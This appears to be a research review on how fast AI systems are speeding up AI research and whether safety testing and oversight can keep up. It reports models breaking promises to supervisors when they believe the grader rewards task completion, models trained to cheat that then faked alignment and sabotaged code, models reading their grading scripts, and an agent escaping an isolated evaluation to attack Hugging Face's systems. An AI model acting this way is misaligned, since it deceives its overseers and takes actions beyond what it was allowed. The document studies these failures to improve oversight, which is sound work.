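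They put the returns to research at about 1 because efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from the relation between training compute and ECI scores that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. Research productivity must therefore rise by about 15% per ECI point for the product to reach 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the product would have reached 1 if switching models had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

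The actual return seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which makes the product of the three quantities a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true product smaller.

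An average over 16 points can hide a steep rise at the end. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal estimate, puts Anthropic's output of code per contributor at 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. More code does not necessarily mean more research, but the trend fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that the return per point has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They consider the effect of capability on research the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

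Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training requires two parts, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will help most where results are easy to check. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, after several observers remarked that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. An oversight team could still find a spurt of two or three doublings hard to handle, especially within a single cycle.

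Progress can be fast even when the product is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models successive development cycles. In its model, higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees acceleration. The present doubling time matters most to a team planning its next evaluation. The team can use $\gamma$ to judge how long a plan based on that doubling time will remain valid.

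The main objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers, human or artificial, need computation to test their ideas. If thought and experiments are complements, many AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for results, and growth would slow. If they are substitutes, better-chosen and smaller experiments could make up for the shortage. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They measured how far the companies shifted towards computation as it became cheaper relative to staff. The elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, was 2.58 when they counted research computation as a whole. It was about zero when they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest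 models, which means that extra thought without extra experiments would achieve nothing. The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computation was always a third of training computation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computation in 2024. Many software improvements may also pay off only in larger training runs, and so would lose value if computation stopped growing. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz notes. The objection is a serious reason to doubt an explosion on fixed hardware, but it is weaker while companies' stocks of chips are still growing quickly.

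*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that experts disagree on whether progress will accelerate or plateau. It adds that new data may not resolve the disagreement, since the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold speed-up works in the opposite direction, from the observed pace of progress to what AI must already be doing for researchers. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of training computation and software efficiency add, and software has to carry the whole increase if AI speeds up nothing else. For an overall speed-up of $s$, the speed-up in software must be

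$$x = s + (s-1)\frac{g_T}{g_A}$$

where $g_T$ and $g_A$ are the earlier growth rates of training computation and software efficiency. To double the overall pace, software must improve three times as fast if the two had been growing equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software had been growing twice as quickly as computation. Cotra's range of two to three times, squared on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, gives the four- to ninefold speed-up in labour.

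The adjustment from there to about ten accounts for ideas running out sooner. Hiring and new chips kept up with the growing difficulty of research at the old pace. At the new pace, the difficulty grows faster but the human workforce doesn't, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the same speed.

A tenfold speed-up is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report for internal models. Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having nine extra colleagues. At that rate, each researcher would do about two and a half years' work during a 90-day oversight cycle.

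The calculation could fail at several points, starting with its premise. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Because the method squares the software figure, a modest change in the starting estimate makes a large difference to the result.

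Another weak point is the treatment of computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computation. METR is confident that training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but computation for experiments is a separate input. If it grew in step with labour, no squaring would be needed, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's 80% to below half.

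The table shows the effect of both doubts, assuming that software and training computation had been growing equally fast. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed if AI adds only labour | Labour speed-up needed if experiments grow in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

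In July, Kwa used the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research output varies with labour to the power 0.55 to calculate that doubling the pace of R&D takes a labour speed-up of only about 3.5. This is lower than Cotra's figure mostly because Kwa calculated what it takes to double the pace of research, while Cotra calculated what it takes to double overall capability growth, part of which comes from training computation that AI hasn't sped up.

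Kwa also estimated the speed-up from the code that Anthropic's staff produce. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, they are $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard model. This estimate barely depends on how easily coding can replace other work, but it drops to around 2 if AI-written code is nearly twice as long for the same purpose. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. By this method, coding agents alone could produce Cotra's tenfold speed-up only if each person were producing 100 times as much code as before. So either AI had begun to speed up a lot of work besides coding by the autumn, or Cotra's figure is too high.

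Even a true tenfold speed-up would not show that progress now compounds. If labour makes up half of research effort, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the effort. Spread over the 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, effort grows by about 7% per point, half of what their condition for compounding requires. The answer depends on the return on the newest models, which nobody outside the companies can yet calculate. Cotra observes that, if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half.

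## Judging how large a capability step safety tests can cover

METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon of the best public models is roughly the 113 days that passed before its November review. Developers lose little by relying on tests of a model one doubling behind if those tests still predict how the new model behaves. Otherwise, the results provide little evidence about the model now in use.

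The tolerable step is the largest capability increase over which safety evidence from the earlier system still applies to the later one. Oversight keeps up as long as capability growth per oversight cycle does not exceed this step. If capability doubles every 110 days, a tolerable step of 1.5 times allows a cycle of 64 days, and a step of 4 times allows 220 days.

There is no accepted figure for how large a capability step safety tests can cover. The closest are the early testing intervals in company policies, which ranged from a doubling of effective compute to a sixfold increase. These intervals set how often to test, but they don't establish how much more capable a model can become before earlier results stop applying.

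No single step size will probably suit all safety tests, because some evidence goes out of date faster than others. If a dangerous task takes an expert 40 hours and a model has a time horizon of two hours, one doubling still leaves the horizon at a tenth of the task's length, and testers can watch the margin shrink. Tests showing that a model *won't* do something it is able to do, such as deceive a supervisor, have no such margin, because the next model could behave differently without being any better at deception.

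Continuity doesn't supply the figure either. Let $b(c)$ be the rate at which a model of capability $c$ misbehaves in some test. If $b$ is continuous, a small enough step changes it as little as anyone likes, but "small enough" could be tiny. A safety plan needs a limit on steepness, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

$$|b(c_2) - b(c_1)| \le K\,|c_2 - c_1|$$

If testers can accept an error of $\epsilon$, the tolerable step is at least $\epsilon/K$. For example, if the rate never changes by more than two percentage points per ECI point and testers can accept an error of four percentage points, they can safely cover two ECI points. If the rate climbs by 40 percentage points per ECI point somewhere on the curve, they can cover only a tenth of a point there, which is a tenth of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The curve is continuous in both cases. Much of the argument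 about small steps therefore depends on whether $K$ is modest everywhere, and whether anyone would know about a steep part before reaching it.

### The case that small steps are enough

Christiano expects mediocre versions of almost anything to come before great ones, because mediocre versions are easier to build. By the same reasoning, clumsy deception should appear before skilled deception, and failed attempts to escape a test environment before successful ones.

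Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues that continuous progress would produce systems "somewhere in between", such as models that reason fairly generally but plan badly, and models that tend to deceive but hide it poorly. Throughout training, developers could test a model on tripwires, which are tasks that tempt it to deceive. A model that is very bad at deception shouldn't become lethally good at it in one training step, so developers could see its score on these tasks rising and stop training. They would have more than one chance to correct the problem, and might use each generation of models to help align the next.

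Developers could also extrapolate the trends they see, and there is some evidence that training is regular enough for this. Yuchen (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, identified regularities in reinforcement learning that held across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. A method built on them extrapolates the final change in a model's parameters from a short early period of training and keeps more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But the 96% figure measures only ability, and two models with nearly the same reasoning scores can still differ in the rare situations that matter for safety.

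Kulveit also observes that people who expect a jump in one quantity tend to expect jumps in the others, although one doesn't logically imply the rest. Likewise, steady progress on a capability index is weak evidence that honesty changes steadily too.

### How small risks add up

Splitting a large capability step into smaller ones may not reduce the total risk. If one large step carries a 2% chance of an undetected catastrophe and developers split it into ten equal steps, the total depends on how risk changes with step size. If each small step carries a tenth of the risk, the total is still about 2%. If risk falls with the square of the step's size, the total drops to about 0.2%. But some risks, such as a misconfigured test environment, come with every new model, however slight the improvement. If those keep the risk of each step at 2%, the ten steps together carry about 18%. In general, if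 a step of size $s$ carries a small risk proportional to $s^k$, splitting it into $n$ equal parts multiplies the total risk by about $n^{1-k}$, so splitting reduces risk only when $k$ is above 1.

The best reply to this arithmetic is that developers can learn from small steps. A small step tends to produce a small failure, which they can survive and study, and a system that is not fundamentally different from the last is easier to reason about. But this helps only if developers stop to study each step. When danger builds up slowly, each step looks much like the previous one, which went fine, so people may examine it less carefully than they would a single dramatic leap.

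### Thresholds and the sharp left turn

A smooth improvement can have an abrupt effect when it crosses a threshold. In the early twentieth century, the range of aeroplanes and the speed of ocean liners both increased gradually. In 1919 an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, and the record crossing time fell from more than four days to about 16 hours. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, but until then they couldn't fly far enough to beat a ship across the Atlantic.

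In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a threshold of this kind for AI, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to eventually start generalising across many fields at once, including fields it never trained on, while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. He argues that false beliefs and bad plans lead to failures an AI can learn from, whatever its goals, but that mistaken goals produce no such feedback. His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but their general intelligence later enabled contraception as well as spaceflight. If Soares is right, safety tests from before the turn are weak evidence about models after it, however small the change between them.

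Christiano replies to the argument from evolution that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology. He argues that a process smoothly changes the quantity it optimises but can change other quantities abruptly. Developers optimise for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain can open up a vast range of skills, and that engineers could find such a change too.

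Christiano's reply also gives less reason to expect smooth change in safety than in capability. Developers can train directly on behaviour they can grade, but a model's behaviour when nobody is grading it is a side effect of that training, much as engineering ability was a side effect of evolution. By Christiano's reasoning, it could therefore change abruptly.

So far, the strongest version of Soares's prediction has not come true. Models have become general enough to help run AI research, and developers still correct them with broadly familiar methods. These corrections are unreliable, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but they have not all failed at once. However, existing models may not have reached the point that Soares's argument is about.

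### When the warning is smaller than the danger

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on a sudden gain in general ability. He says people can nearly always find a precursor to a dramatic event in hindsight, but the precursor need not have given a proportionate warning. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, it was almost able to do so, yet it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these didn't fly at, say, a fifth of its speed.

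He thinks the problem is worse for a hostile AI, because the small step from hiding 95% of what it does to hiding everything removes its reason to behave well. Operators may also mistake an early system's avoidance of actions they disapprove of for good behaviour, when it has only learned what gets noticed.

The reactor also supplies a good reply, because the people who built it were not surprised. Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ new ones, the pile multiplies the neutrons from a source by

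$$M = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The multiplication, $1/(1-k)$, is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when $k$ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1. Its reciprocal, $1-k$, falls steadily to zero, so someone tracking it could see the threshold coming even though the power output alone would have given almost no warning.

Fermi knew which quantity to watch because he had a theory of nuclear chain reactions. Nobody has an equally good theory of dangerous behaviour in AI, and unlike uranium, a deceptive model could distort the measurements.

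Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a change in research priorities based on this lack of theory. Apollo tests AI systems for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers don't want. It now gives these tests lower priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and focuses instead on how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape behaviour. Taken literally, the quoted statement means the tolerable step for scheming is smaller than one model generation.

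### A theory of which behaviours spread

In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues presented the beginnings of such a theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as pursuing reward for its own sake.

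The general idea can be seen in a standard equation from evolutionary biology. If training makes each action more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, the share $p$ of actions that show some trait changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p)$$

where $s$ is the difference in average reward between actions with the trait and actions without it. The trait doesn't have to cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depends only on the quality of an action, and the trait is merely associated with quality. An equation for the pressure on the trait tracked its rate closely in the simulation, and a trait that no action displayed could not rise.

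If a behaviour must exist at some low rate before training can spread it, testers have a precursor to look for. But in a real neural network, training on one kind of task also changes behaviour on others, so a trait can appear where nobody has seen it before.

Testers can also miss a behaviour that occurs at a low rate. When $s$ is constant, the odds of the behaviour, $p/(1-p)$, grow exponentially. The table starts with a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

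| Doublings of the odds | Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it at least once in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 62% |
| 10 | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 77% | Almost 100% |

Testers who examine a model every five doublings will probably catch the behaviour while it is rare, and will certainly see it once it reaches 9%. If they test only every 15 doublings, they will probably see nothing the first time and find the behaviour dominant the second. Testing more often or running more trials would reduce this risk. With 30,000 trials at the start, they would have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The largest step the tests can cover therefore depends on how much testing is done as well as on the model.

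Some thresholds might be predictable. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate once training is varied enough, and it takes more variety when such reasoning is rarer at the start. The boundary is close to a straight line when the required variety is plotted against the starting frequency on logarithmic scales. Nobody has yet shown that real training has such a boundary, but if it does, developers could locate it with small models and estimate where a large one would cross it.

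### Reward-seeking in one training run

The best direct evidence on how such behaviour changes comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints, or saved copies, from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was becoming a reward-seeker, which does what it believes its grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model act alike, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

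The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. With three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, this took 36 retrained models for each checkpoint.

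The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, trended upward during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was large and nearly steady on two of the four main sets. On the other two it was smaller, and for some pairs of parties it was uncertain or slightly negative. The change looks more gradual than sudden, but four checkpoints are too few to rule out a jump between two of them.

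The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can finish its task only by using the tool. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke the promise.

| What the model believes the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

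Between the early and late checkpoints, the rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9% when the model believed honesty was being graded, but more than doubled when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A tester who checked only the first case would have reported an improvement. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. Safety evidence can thus go out of date while test scores improve, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears from a system that learns what its operators notice.

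A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. But the honesty comparison covers only two checkpoints of one run, and the invented documents themselves affected the results. At the early checkpoint, both versions lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. The effect may need more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or it may depend on details of o3's training. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on their tasks. Cheating training raised the average pull towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only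 from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So a tolerable step measured on one family of models may be wrong for another.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic and Redwood Research shows a model developing new kinds of behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic used in production. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage, including in the experiment's code. A developer who had measured only cheating would have seen the precursor but would still have had to guess what it would lead to.

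### Had earlier tests predicted the Hugging Face attack?

*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on several OpenAI models left a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had meant to be isolated, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to find out what they could do.

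There had been precursors in a broad sense. In 2025, researchers reported that training versions of o3 often searched for and read the scripts that graded them. This showed that the models would target the evaluation instead of the task, but it gave no estimate of how likely a model was to break out and attack another company. OpenAI relied on the isolation to hold, so its working prediction was wrong, whatever its earlier tests had found.

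Supporters of small steps can reasonably point to the precursors, and Yudkowsky's side can reply that these were far milder than the event. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have needed to use tests on earlier models to forecast how often the new agents would try to leave the environment and how often they would succeed. The forecast would have needed a date showing that it came before the event, because an explanation written afterwards can make almost any event look predictable.

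### Forecasting the next model's results

Developers can check whether their steps are too large by making such forecasts routinely. Before testing a new model, they use results from earlier models to predict its rate on each safety test, and record the prediction with a range of uncertainty. After the test, they compare the prediction with the result. It is best to compare odds, because a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% barely changes them.

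Here is an invented record for one kind of deception, with 300 trials for each model.

| Model | Forecast rate | Observed rate | Observed odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| C | 4% | 5% | 1.3 |
| D | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |

The error for model C could easily be chance, since random variation alone can shift the odds by a factor of about 1.7 with 300 trials and a rate of 5%. The error for D is far too large to be chance, so the developers' evidence from C did not cover the step to D. They should take a smaller step next time, or find out what changed before taking another. Google DeepMind's researchers can accept surprises that are not too large, frequent or general, and a record like this would show when surprises were becoming too large, too frequent and too general.

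The developers can use old models to make a first estimate of the tolerable step. They could use model A to forecast C and D as well as B, and see how quickly the errors grow with the difference in capability. The largest difference at which the errors stay acceptable is their estimate for that test. They would have to keep the test and conditions the same throughout, because a new kind of safety training can make a forecast inaccurate even when the step in capability is small.

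A forecast also counts as wrong when the result is better than predicted. If deception falls much further than forecast, the correction may have worked unusually well, or the model may have learned to recognise the test, a possibility raised by the falling rate in the o3 experiment. Some forecasts should therefore cover conditions in which the model has reason to believe that nobody is grading honesty, and others should cover incidents in real use. Even a long record of accurate forecasts shows only that there was no threshold in the range already covered, and can't rule out one just beyond the newest model.

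The other weakness is that developers see the first large forecasting error only after the model that caused it exists. They can reduce this delay by forecasting from one checkpoint to the next within a training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) for OpenAI's alignment blog, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. If a forecast fails badly halfway through a run, developers can still stop training before the model is finished and in use.

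## Testing whether AI can speed up oversight as much as research

Auditing every checkpoint takes far more labour than testing finished models, and AI systems could supply that labour. Google DeepMind's argument that progress could stay gradual relative to safety effort depends on AI supplying it. Its researchers expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety.

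Suppose 200 people work on safety and capability doubles every 110 days, so each doubling gets 22,000 person-days of analysis. If capability starts to double every 11 days, but AI systems raise the safety workforce to the equivalent of 2,000 people, each doubling still gets 22,000 person-days, so progress is no faster relative to safety effort.

AI can speed up oversight as much as research only if safety effort grows as fast as capabilities effort, people can trust what the AI systems find, and every essential stage of the oversight cycle speeds up. Extra labour doesn't help with a stage that is waiting for something else. Google DeepMind's researchers describe the handover to AI as a period of elevated risk, when people will have to decide quickly and will need efficient ways to check safety research done by AI.

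Labour is probably the easiest part of oversight to speed up. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The figure covers all research, so we can't tell from it how much of the labour went to safety. The agents also still needed people to steer them, and over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but warns that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

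### How much a partial speed-up helps

In a 90-day oversight cycle, AI might make 60 days of the work ten times faster, while the other 30 days, perhaps spent waiting for faults to appear in ordinary use, take as long as before. The cycle would then take 36 days, making it 2.5 times faster. If capabilities also doubled ten times faster, every 11 days instead of every 110, the number of doublings per cycle would rise from 0.8 to 3.3. By the end of a cycle, the newest model would be almost ten times as capable as the one under study, up from 1.8 times.

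The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f$ at two thirds, the cycle can become at most three times faster, however large $s$ is. Better tools for the same 60 days would therefore achieve little more, and the developers' best option is to shorten the other 30 days. The table keeps the 90-day starting point and the tenfold speed-ups but varies how much of the cycle can't be accelerated.

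| Days that resist acceleration | New length of cycle | Doublings per cycle | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63 days | 5.7 | 53 |
| 30 | 36 days | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 18 days | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 9 days | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Amdahl's law also applies to capabilities research, which has slow stages too. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and limited computing power may also slow research. If capabilities progress sped up only twofold, to one doubling every 55 days, a 36-day oversight cycle would contain about 0.7 doublings, and capabilities would grow less per cycle than before. So a partial speed-up of oversight can be enough when research has also sped up only partially, but not if research has fewer stages that are hard to speed up than oversight does.

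Some oversight stages are already falling behind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool adds something to human review, but the result doesn't show that it could replace human reviewers.

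How much AI can speed up checking depends on the subject. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that anyone can verify a machine-checkable mathematical proof in minutes, while checks in engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind. Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI safety effort, also suggests testing AI throughout training. Chip factories measure a wafer at each step of production, so they learn which step failed while they can still act on it, whereas most testing of frontier AI happens at the end. Testing throughout training could remove some work from the cycle altogether, which helps more than doing it faster at the end.

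### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap can widen because the research needs more oversight or because the company achieves less oversight.

Automating AI R&D raises the need for oversight because AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions to check, and because each decision matters more when the next model could be much more capable. AI could also lower the need by making fewer mistakes than people. But if a company produces eight times as much code and halves the error rate, it still has four times as many errors to find.

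AI can take over routine work and leave researchers more time for oversight, although they might spend that time on capabilities instead. AI tools can also do some of the checking. AI systems leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But a company's capacity for oversight falls if it cuts its research staff, if the remaining researchers lose their hands-on knowledge of the code, or if the results become too hard for people to understand.

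Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The table groups the ones that bear most directly on whether oversight is keeping up.

| What a company needs to know | What it can measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research | AI performance on both kinds of research task; staff estimates of productivity gains | Existing tests mostly cover software engineering |
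| How well its oversight could detect sabotage | Share of deliberately planted sabotage that it detects in controlled tests | Tests may not resemble real work |
| How much oversight staff perform | Researchers' time spent on oversight | Tracking time raises privacy concerns |
| How much oversight the research needs | AI use in high-stakes decisions; incidents of AI subverting research; actions AI may take without approval | Incidents are hard to define and detect |
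| Whether the gap is growing | Share of AI-produced work with defects, broken down by how much oversight it received | Collecting the data takes the most effort, and defects surface late |

They recommend combining metrics because most are ambiguous alone. For example, Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. This could mean that Claude is making fewer mistakes or that staff are noticing fewer. A company could find out which by rechecking a sample of the work and counting the defects. Staff surveys are easy to run, but their results need particular caution. METR (2026) gave little weight to one at Anthropic, partly because its own earlier research found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

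### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important if safety is to keep pace. Its researchers have also produced some of the best evidence that alignment research can be automated.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem mirrors that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

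$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $P$ is the strong model's performance after weak supervision, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own performance, and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined agent time and a bill of about $18,000. They were only slightly faster than the people on the calendar, but their result was about four times as good.

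The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the idea badly, but they also note that the agents tend to exploit features of the specific models and data they work with.

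In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and kept those that improved several safety tests without significantly harming general ability. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's performance on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

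For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck.

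The experiment most like a real oversight cycle used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this worked reliably, developers might correct a fault in days instead of weeks. But the score comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covers only the ten faults. The two models are only two ECI points apart, so the result is little evidence about larger gaps in capability.

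Both studies depend on having a score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days. An automated researcher running one experiment at a time can finish 48 a day if each takes half an hour, but only ten a month if each takes three days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

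Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, where people still seem to be needed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents that create benchmarks. It found that human contributions were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with the ideas, and that current agents are not good enough at locating where another agent has gamed its task. METR similarly found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. For now, adding agents can speed up the search for a high score but can't do much to make that score trustworthy.

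### How a safety assessment can be wrong without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. Agent N and human researchers gather evidence about Agent N+1 and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, N+1 goes into use and helps assess N+2. The plan relies on the continuity premise because the step to N+1 has to be small enough for Agent N to do the necessary research.

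Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong, even though no agent intends harm. They leave aside cases in which Agent N sabotages the work, or in which the researchers fail to find a solution and know it.

They trace the problem to tasks that lack a clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, adjust the training and measure again, but safety researchers can't put a powerful model somewhere it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Instead they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply about the real case. If people judge this badly, agents that learn from their feedback will too.

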